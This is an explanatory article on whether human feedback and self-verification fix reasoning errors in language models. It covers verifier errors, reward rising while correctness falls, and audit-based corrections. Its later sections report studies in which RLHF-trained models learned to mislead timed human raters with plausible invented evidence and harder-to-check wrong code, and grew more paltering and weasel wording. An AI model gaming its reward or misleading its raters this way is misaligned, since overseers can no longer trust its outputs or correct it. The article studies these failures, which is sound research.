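# Whether human feedback and self-verification reliably correct reasoning errors in language models

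## How language models reason and what training rewards

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it can write out its working before it states an answer, and developers call this working the model's reasoning, or chain of thought. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that it can contain mistakes even in seemingly simple cases. Two remedies are common. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on human judgements of its outputs. The other is self-verification, in which the model checks its own work, either while it answers or during training, where the result of the check serves as a reward. Researchers disagree about how far these remedies correct reasoning errors, partly because "correct" can mean that final answers improve, that the working becomes sound, or that mistakes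 disappear even where the checker cannot detect them. A model's answers can improve even when much of its working does not.

A small arithmetic problem is enough to keep these apart. Nine boxes hold 5 pens each, and 5 pens go missing. How many pens remain? A model might write any of these:

- Attempt A: 9 × 5 = 45, then 45 − 5 = 40.
- Attempt B: 9 × 5 = 50, then 50 − 10 = 40.
- Attempt C: 9 × 5 = 50, then 50 − 5 = 45.

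The right answer is 40. Attempt A is sound. Attempt B reaches 40 through two mistakes that cancel out, because its product is 5 too large and it then subtracts 5 pens too many. Attempt C gets the multiplication wrong, accounts for the missing pens correctly, and ends with the wrong answer. A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer, and a step is a single calculation or inference within it. A trajectory can therefore have a correct answer and no correct steps, as in Attempt B.

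### Why an early mistake stays

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything written so far. It then picks one, appends it and repeats. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) expresses the probability of a whole text y, given a question x, as a product of these choices:

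P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Once a model has written "9 × 5 = 50", the probability of every later token depends on that line. The model cannot erase the line, though it may still write "wait, that should be 45" a few lines later. However, a continuation that treats 50 as correct may well be more likely.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model of how fast reasoning errors could compound. If q is the chance that a step fails when everything before it is right, and c measures how much earlier failures add to that chance, then step t fails with a probability of about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q at 1% and c at 0.1, values chosen here only for illustration, the twentieth step fails about 6% of the time. The paper does not fit q or c to data, and the formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, so it is best read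 as an intuition.

There is some direct evidence that mistakes carry forward. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took two open models' correct solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They fed each solution back to the model as the first step of a new attempt, sometimes after changing its answer by 1 or 10. The models finished correctly 94.8% and 71.4% of the time when the first step was unaltered, but 28.5% and 37.0% of the time when it was altered. This is a harsh test because the planted step already looks like a finished solution, and the models still recovered in roughly a third of cases.

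Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied naturally occurring errors. They split a small model's reasoning trajectories on competition problems into segments. A much stronger model labeled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. Over 85% of the switches from valid to invalid came in the first 30% of the trajectory. After the switch, the text usually stayed coherent from line to line while building on the wrong premise. The researchers also restarted each failed trajectory several times from its last valid segment. For more than 20% of the failed trajectories, at least one restart reached the right answer. In those cases the model probably had the knowledge it needed but made a reasoning error, though a test of final answers alone would also count restarts that succeeded by luck.

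Later mistakes can do more damage than early ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that swapping an arithmetic operator cut accuracy by about 70% at the first position tested and by about 81% in the final step. The paper attributes this to the model having room to compensate after an early error. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, which concerns where errors begin, not how much harm each one does. The percentages quoted here from Liao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, so they may not carry over to the strongest systems, although the token-by-token mechanism does.

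### Kinds of reasoning error

It helps to separate three sorts of mistake, because different checks catch them.

A calculation slip, such as 9 × 5 = 50, is an arithmetic or symbolic mistake made "despite a correct setup and plan" (*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, 2025). An invalid inference is a step that does not follow from what came before. In the second line of Attempt B, 50 − 10 = 40 is correct arithmetic, but nothing in the question justifies subtracting 10. A missing fact is a failure of knowledge, which *ReasoningLens* (2026) defines as incorrect recall or misuse of an established fact. If the question had asked about a gross of pens and the model used 100 for a gross instead of 144, the answer would be wrong even if every later step were correct. A calculator would catch the slip but not the wrong value for a gross, and a checker would have to return to the question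 to catch the unjustified subtraction.

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, give some idea of how common each sort of error is. They classified by hand 583 problems that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had answered wrongly from MATH, a benchmark of school and early university mathematics. Logical errors appeared 230 times, misunderstandings of the problem 185 times, arithmetic or algebraic errors 135 times, and gaps in mathematical knowledge only 32 times. Some problems fell into several classes. The most common specific error, with 77 cases, was misusing a theorem, for instance where its preconditions did not hold. In another 37 cases, the model derived the correct result but gave a different final answer.

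These counts describe one model on one benchmark. They also exclude any trajectory like Attempt B, because the researchers selected only problems whose final answers were wrong.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, something scores them, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier here is whatever decides whether an attempt or a step is acceptable. It can be a person, a program, a separately trained model, or the model itself.

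RLHF starts from human preference. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of behaviour and picked the better one, and the researchers fitted a reward function that would explain the choices. With language models, a person compares two responses to the same prompt. A reward model, typically a language model adapted to output a single score r, then learns to predict such choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula:

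P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If the gap is 2, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The language model then trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

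The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, so a model trained only to maximize its scores can produce bad outputs that score well. The 2017 work already allowed for human error by assuming that raters err at a constant rate, however obvious the better clip is. Random errors of that kind mostly add noise, but if raters consistently preferred confident but wrong explanations, the reward model would learn that preference.

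An external check can replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective above but replaces the learned score with a function that returns a fixed reward (10 in those experiments) if the output is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, without checking the working. For code, a test suite can serve as the check.

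Many current models go through both preference training and RLVR. Lambert describes preference training as largely shaping style and qualities that are hard to quantify, and RLVR as improving performance where a program can check the result. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combines the two in its last stage.

The remaining source of feedback is the model's own judgment, called self-verification. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the same model can both solve a problem and verify the solution. The developer gives the model the question and its working, with an instruction to judge them. The output may be a written critique, or a score equal to the probability that the critique opens with the word "Correct". Other methods skip the critique and reward whichever answer most of the model's own samples give. These methods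 need no reference answer or human rater, so developers can use them on problems that have neither.

Any of these verifiers can score the whole attempt, which is called trajectory-level training, or each step, which is called step-level training. Step-level training often uses a trained scorer called a process reward model. Xiao and Zhu motivate step scores with an example much like Attempt B. A model solving 2x + 4 = 10 halves 10 to get 5, then subtracts 2 for no good reason and arrives at the correct x = 3.

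### What each check accepts

Suppose four verifiers check the three attempts at the pens problem. The answer check compares the final number with 40. The step check tests every line against the arithmetic and the question. The hurried human reader, who has no answer key, checks whether the plan (multiply, then subtract 5) fits the question but does not redo the multiplication. In the self-check, the same model works through the problem again and repeats its mistake of computing 9 × 5 as 50.

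| | Answer check | Step check | Hurried human reader | Self-check with 9 × 5 = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A (sound, answer 40) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Attempt B (unsound, answer 40) | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Attempt C (unsound, answer 45) | fail | fail | pass | pass |

No two columns agree. The self-check does worst because it rejects the only sound attempt, whose answer of 45 doesn't match the model's own product, and accepts the attempt that repeats the model's mistake. If the model had slipped only the first time and got 45 on the second try, the self-check column would match the step check's, so the self-check's performance depends heavily on whether the solver and the checker share the error. The hurried reader's column also depends on which steps the reader skips. Someone who did the sum in their head and looked only at the last number would pass A and B.

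An incorrect attempt or step that a verifier passes is an accepted error, and in this table only the step check has none.

### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, π, which assigns a probability to each possible output and depends on the model's weights, θ. A policy-gradient update changes the weights like this:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient term, ∇ log π(y | x), gives the direction to move the weights to make attempt y more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. The update makes the attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. With trajectory-level scoring, the same A multiplies the contribution of every token, so when Attempt B earns a reward, the update makes the incorrect step "9 × 5 = 50" more likely along with the final 40. Xiao and Zhu use the term "credit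 assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out which step deserved the reward or the blame.

"Better than expected" requires an expectation. Older methods train a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, samples several attempts at the same question and compares them with one another. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

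A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the three pen attempts are the group and the answer check is the verifier, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Attempts A and B therefore each get an advantage of +0.71, and Attempt C gets −1.41. A toy model that can write only these three attempts might start with a probability of one third for each. A small update adds a tenth of each advantage to the logarithm of that attempt's weight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This raises A and B to 35.6% each and lowers C to 28.8%. With the self-check as verifier, the same arithmetic raises C to 38.2% and lowers A and B to 30.9% each. Real implementations also limit the size of each update and usually add the divergence penalty, but the direction of the update still comes from comparing rewards within the group.

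Because each attempt is scored relative to the others in its group, the advantages are zero when all the attempts pass or all fail, and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

### Checking while answering and checking to train

The same verifier can be used during training or while the model is answering. When answering, the model can draft a solution, review it and revise it, or it can write several solutions and let a verifier pick one. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a wrong verdict affects only the current answer.

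When developers use a verifier's verdicts as training rewards, the verdicts change the model's weights, so they still affect its answers after the verifier is removed. An isolated wrong verdict among many thousands has little effect, but a verifier that consistently accepts the same mistake repeatedly pushes the model towards it.

In practice the two can overlap. Xiao and Zhu describe how large-scale reinforcement learning has produced models that pause in the middle of a solution, recognise a mistake and backtrack, without labelled examples of doing so. These models check their work as part of the solution, but training may still reward them according to an outside answer key. A reported gain from "self-verification" could therefore come from a model that reviews its work before it is scored against an answer key, or from one that scores its own work.

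## The argument that a model's own checks may teach wrong reasoning

When a model scores its own work during training, a mistake that it fails to notice earns the same reward as a correct solution. Many researchers have raised this worry in some form, and the argument does not belong to any one of them. It has three premises:

1. Correctness affects training only through the verifier's verdicts.
2. When a model judges its own reasoning, its verdicts share the gaps and biases of its solutions.
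3. Optimisation makes whatever the verifier accepts more likely.

If these premises hold, training can strengthen the errors a verifier accepts along with correct reasoning. Premises 1 and 3 apply to every verifier, including human raters and test suites. Premise 2 is specific to self-verification and implies that a model will tend to accept the mistakes it tends to make.

The argument supports only the conclusion that training a model with its own checks is unreliable, because a higher reward does not guarantee sounder reasoning. Such training may still help, since a verifier that accepts some errors may reject many more.

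*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues (2023) with showing that models often fail to repair their reasoning without informative signals from outside. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, argues that training on answers that are correct by luck "teaches the flawed reasoning". In that paper, checking each step rejected about 34% of the solutions that checking only the answer would have kept. Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *Model Sees but Does Not Learn*, argue that a small model that imitates a stronger model's whole trajectory also learns the mistaken steps that the trajectory later corrects. When they stopped a 7-billion-parameter model from learning anything before the final correction, its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 67.8% to 71.3%.

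None of these works defends the strong conclusion, and there is evidence against it. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) further trained a model that had stopped improving under RLVR, this time letting it criticise and revise its own attempts. Its accuracy before any revision rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. An answer key still decided the reward, so the result shows that a model's own feedback can help, but not that its verdicts can replace the key.

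### How well the first two premises hold

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, but its consequences can be large. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju studied a training loop in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026). In this loop, a small model answers questions, a stronger model accepts or rejects each answer, and the small model trains on replacements for the rejected ones. The researchers kept an answer key that the loop could not use. On school-level word problems, the error rate estimated from the stronger model's verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%.

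These figures come from a single training run. Fine-tuning on the replacements damaged the small model, and the verdicts did not reflect the damage. Accepted errors did not cause the decline, since accepted answers never entered the training data. The experiment therefore supports premise 1 but provides little evidence about premise 3.

The evidence on premise 2 is mixed. Wu and Raghunathan found that a model often missed the flaw in its own solution but could locate it when shown a reference solution. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) notes that when reasoning models re-check a whole solution, they mostly restate the original answer, whether or not it is right. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that verification and revision take up most of the trajectory but correct few errors. *Trust, But Verify* describes "superficial self-reflection" as prevalent.

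However, *ReasoningFlow* also found that models make many smaller checks partway through a solution, about 19 per trajectory, compared with 6 checks of the final answer. Corrections from these smaller checks were more likely to be right than the steps they replaced, so a model's checks share some of its gaps but not all. Some developers also regard checking as easier than solving (e.g. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, 2026).

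Using a different model as the verifier does not remove the problem. Rajput and colleagues held the verifier fixed and varied the model that produced the answers. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. They attribute this to stronger models making subtler mistakes. A stronger verifier accepted far fewer errors on hard mathematics problems, but it also rejected many correct answers. Adding more judges may not help much either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

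### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Suppose that 40% of a model's attempts are correct, and that the verifier accepts all of these, accepts another 10% that are wrong, and rejects the rest. If a developer keeps only the accepted attempts, the share of correct attempts doubles from 40% to 80%, but the share of accepted errors also doubles, from 10% to 20%.

This is still a good trade, because wrong attempts of all kinds have fallen from 60% to 20%. But the filter leaves the ratio of correct attempts to accepted errors at four to one, and applying it again changes nothing, since every remaining attempt passes. Training can do something that a filter cannot, which is to change the ratio:

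| | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | Average reward | Errors among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| After filtering | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| A possible later state of training | 38% | 42% | 20% | 80% | 52.5% |

In the later state, the average reward has risen from 50% to 80% while correctness has fallen from 40% to 38%. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real training may or may not shift the ratio in this direction.

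### Random and systematic errors

The main reply to premise 3 is that accepted errors may simply wash out. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier by J, the share of correct attempts that it accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. At the start of the example above, the verifier accepts all the correct attempts and 10 of every 60 wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the probability b of a wrong attempt changes over time according to

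db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, b falls towards zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Experiments on Python programming, with artificially flipped rewards, reproduced the boundary at zero.

The prediction that noise does not affect the final result assumes unlimited training and no divergence penalty, but in practice training budgets are limited. For these experiments, Gupta and Joshi list final scores of 16.0 and 14.6 with noisy rewards at J = 0.3, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The 14.6 came from the verifier that erred mostly by accepting wrong programs.

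Applied to the example, this model predicts that the accepted errors will die out, so training could never reach the later state in the table. This prediction depends on the assumption that every wrong attempt has the same one-in-six chance of acceptance, which means that any particular mistake receives less reward on average than a correct solution. If the verifier instead always accepted one kind of mistake and always rejected the others, that mistake would receive as much reward as a correct solution, even though J would still be 0.83.

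Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors of this sort by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an accurate verifier that they had deliberately altered. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did rejecting correct answers in a particular format. Accepting every response that contained a chosen word did more damage. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its arithmetic stayed mostly correct but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something resembling code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the unaltered verifier.

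Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model used the pattern before training and whether responses with the pattern were better or worse than average. The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training went. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, yet training with it went worse.

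Systematic errors do not always spread, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied gaps that already existed in a set of programming tests, rather than planted ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on separate problems, and that accepted errors did not grow over 800 training steps. They also describe a study closer to the case in premise 2, which replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong references rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%.

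Premise 3 is therefore too simple. An accepted error has to be one the model can learn to produce, and it has to compete with correct solutions that earn the same reward.

### When the share of accepted errors grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what decides that competition. They divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H, which they call "hacks") and rejected ones (N). Write p for the probability that the verifier accepts a response, which is also the average reward, and q for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correctness is then p(1 − q). It falls while the reward rises whenever

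p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ

where a dot marks a rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost because errors make up more of what passes, and the right side is the correctness gained because more passes overall. At the start of the worked example, p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, so q would have to rise by more than 1.6 percentage points for every point of extra acceptance.

To find out when q rises, the paper gives each group of responses a score, s. This is the direction in which to move the model's weights so that the logarithm of the group's probability increases fastest. The log odds of an accepted error against a correct response, z = log(p_H / p_G), then change at the rate

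ż = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The share of accepted errors grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The term containing q is the hack bias, which is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common.

The other term is the leakage from correctness to hacks. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose correct responses differ from rejected ones mainly in having a tidy final line. If learning to write that line helps shortcuts more than it helps full solutions, leakage is positive. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, the share of errors shrinks.

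The simplest case has one question and three possible responses, one of each kind, each with its own adjustable weight. The formula then reduces to ż = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so the more common accepted response gains on the other. With 10% accepted errors and 40% correct responses, ż is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.15, and the errors become less common relative to the correct responses. The later state in the table could not arise in this case. It requires a model whose responses share weights, as in a neural network, in a way that favours the errors.

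Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a toy problem in which a policy chooses among a fixed list of responses to each of eight prompts. Leakage started at −1 and the hack bias at four times the starting share of errors among accepted responses, so that share should grow at first only if it exceeds 25%. When it started at 10%, correctness and reward both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout. Changing only the features of the rejected responses also changed the outcome. With a starting share of 30%, a leakage of +1 caused an early decline, while a leakage of −3 prevented one.

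### What the training record can reveal

The paper proves three limits on a developer's ability to spot growing errors by monitoring the training record. It defines this record broadly, to include every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's weights, its gradients and anything computed from them.

The limit on detection comes from comparing two possible worlds, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Any alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often in both worlds.

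Knowing that some responses are wrong does not show which ones. Any labelling of the accepted responses as correct or wrong fits the record exactly as well as the same labelling with every label swapped. For any accepted response, a method that relies on the record therefore has at least a 50% chance of mislabelling it under one of these two labellings.

Because of the same swap, an update that makes accepted errors rarer in one world makes correct responses rarer in the other. So no rule based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. This applies to the divergence penalty used in RLHF, which limits how far the model's error rate can move from its starting point but not in which direction.

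These limits also apply to self-verification, because the training record includes the model's weights and so covers any further verdict the same model could give, such as a second opinion on its own solution. But they are limits only on what can be guaranteed. They treat every labelling of the accepted responses as possible, and outside knowledge rules many of them out. Anyone who knows that 9 × 5 is 45 can discard most labellings of the pens problem, and a pretrained model has usually learned that too. Self-checks may therefore work well on ordinary tasks. When they do, it is because the model's prior knowledge was right, and no one can confirm that from the training record.

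### Correcting training with audits

Audits can help correct errors that the model's own checks accept, because an audit reveals whether an accepted response is actually correct. The obvious way to use audits, moving the weights against the gradient of the accepted errors, ∇p_H, can suppress correct responses as well as errors because both depend on the same weights.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient, g. The weights then move in the direction

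g − λ · P∇p_H

where λ is the strength of the correction and P is the projection that removes that part. At any given moment, acceptance grows as fast as it would have without the correction, so whatever the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. Accepted errors become rarer if λ‖P∇p_H‖² is larger than ∇p_H · g, that is, if the correction outweighs the push towards errors from the reward.

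If the audits cover all the errors and the correction stays strong enough throughout, the share of errors also has an upper bound:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here κ measures how effective the correction is, and D is the maximum pressure towards errors. The contribution of the starting share fades, but continuing pressure can keep the bound above zero. For example, if D were 0.4 and λκ were 2, the bound would settle at 5%.

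The researchers then tried this on a real but very small language model, with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits using a rule table, which produced a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the verifier would accept a wrong answer copied from the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers.

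After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, acceptance on test problems had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. Correctness reached 97.2% with the projected correction and a full audit. It still reached 95.2% when each accepted response had a one-in-four chance of being audited, which required an average of 72 audits per run.

The partial-audit result is more useful, because a developer who can audit every accepted response already has an accurate verifier. The projection mattered less than the audits. It raised correctness sooner, but correction without it still ended at 98.4% correctness with a full audit and 96.1% with a partial one. The setup favoured errors from the start, since the researchers planted the shortcut and trained the model to use it, and more than half of the accepted responses were already wrong. The experiment shows that reward and correctness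 can diverge almost completely, but not how often this happens in normal training.

Egashira and colleagues found a similar benefit from occasionally using an accurate verifier. Using it on one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving too early, but runs that had collapsed needed it on every other step. In most cases the model still produced the pattern that fooled the faulty verifier, but combined it with correct reasoning.

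### What changes if the assumptions fail

The theory behind these results assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. But a self-check can reject one, as with Attempt A in the pens problem. Total correctness then includes rejected correct responses, so reducing accepted errors no longer guarantees that total correctness improves. For example, if accepted errors fell from 10% to 5% and accepted correct responses rose from 40% to 45%, but rejected correct responses fell from 15% to 5%, total correctness would drop from 55% to 50%. The growth condition still describes the accepted responses, and the three limits still hold.

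The theory also assumes gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously along the exact gradient. Real training takes finite steps, estimates gradients from samples, and often adds clipping or a divergence penalty, any of which can change the course of training. In the toy problem, using finite steps shifted the results by only about 0.01 at the largest learning rate tested. The language-model runs used ordinary sampled updates and showed the predicted pattern, but the formal guarantees do not cover them.

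Finally, the equations assume a fixed verifier, so they leave out any change in which errors the verifier accepts. That assumption fails when a model's own changing verdicts supply the reward.

### Four tests of reliability

The reward cannot establish whether a remedy works, so this requires outside evidence. Four tests are useful, and a method can pass some and fail others.

The most basic test is whether final answers improve by a measure other than the training reward. In the digit task, the model would have looked nearly perfect if judged by the reward alone. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward, and measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

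Another test is whether the steps are sound, which requires someone or something to judge the steps themselves. The 97.2% correctness in the digit task refers only to final answers, since neither the verifier nor the audits checked the intermediate replacements. A high score from a process reward model doesn't show that the steps are sound either, if the model learned its scores from final answers. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) points out that such scores measure how useful a step is for reaching the answer, and can reward steps that are useful but incorrect.

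It also matters how many correct answers a method makes wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, then reviews all its answers. It corrects 12 of the 40 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 30%, and makes 9 of the 60 right ones wrong, a harm rate of 15%. Accuracy rises only from 60% to 63%, even though 21 answers changed between right and wrong. At the same two rates, a model that started with 80 right answers would correct 6 and make 12 wrong, so its accuracy would fall to 74%. Training can also make a model worse on some problems without lowering its average score, if gains on other problems offset the losses.

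The last test is whether the improvement carries over to new problems. The digit task tested this only mildly, with new combinations of familiar rules and inputs. Benchmarks that a model may have seen before are less reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, by 21.4 points on a subset of MATH, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on a newer competition, and other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had memorized the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the test set. A gain on one older benchmark with one family of models is therefore weak evidence, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen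 model.

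## What human approval rewards

Human raters verify answers with limited time and knowledge. In RLHF, an error can earn reward because raters miss it or because the reward model trained on their choices never learned to penalise it. Errors that raters consistently miss matter most.

### An experiment with timed raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

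The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a task-specific reward model, which was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They trained another version with a general reward model, which was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used a rule to imitate the raters. Raters in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between the rule's results and the raters' judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters.

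People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but the raters' verdicts changed a lot:

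| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often raters approved an output | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares like with like.

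The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more plausible. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

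As a control, the researchers also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### Whether the experiment reflects ordinary RLHF

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not assess whether an answer was right. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. When they reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

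Rad and colleagues' measure J helps explain this. J is the share of correct attempts that a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. A reward model without access to the passage probably has a J close to zero, so its rewards do little to train the language model to answer correctly, though they can still favour arguments that sound good.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but changing the model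 or prompt was enough to stop the decline.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a rater with no time to check a long text, and that many companies still truncate inputs during training. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentioned neither choice.

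The raters in the original study had the passage and still approved more of the wrong answers after training. So the finding holds for the models they rated, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. The corrected run doesn't rule out the effect either, because no people judged its outputs. About 28% of its answers were still wrong, and those may or may not have become more convincing.

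This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward was a rule the researchers wrote, not a model of human preferences, so the result shows what can happen when a check is as shallow as a hurried rater's.

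*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence that approval can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received a perfect satisfaction rating, well above the starting level. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). These are faults of wording, though, and may not correlate with reasoning errors.

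### Confident errors

Tone is one reason raters miss mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models respond either cautiously or assertively, and crowdworkers marked the errors in each response. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

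The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing the most in assertive responses and the fewest in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in responses written without instructions about tone, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

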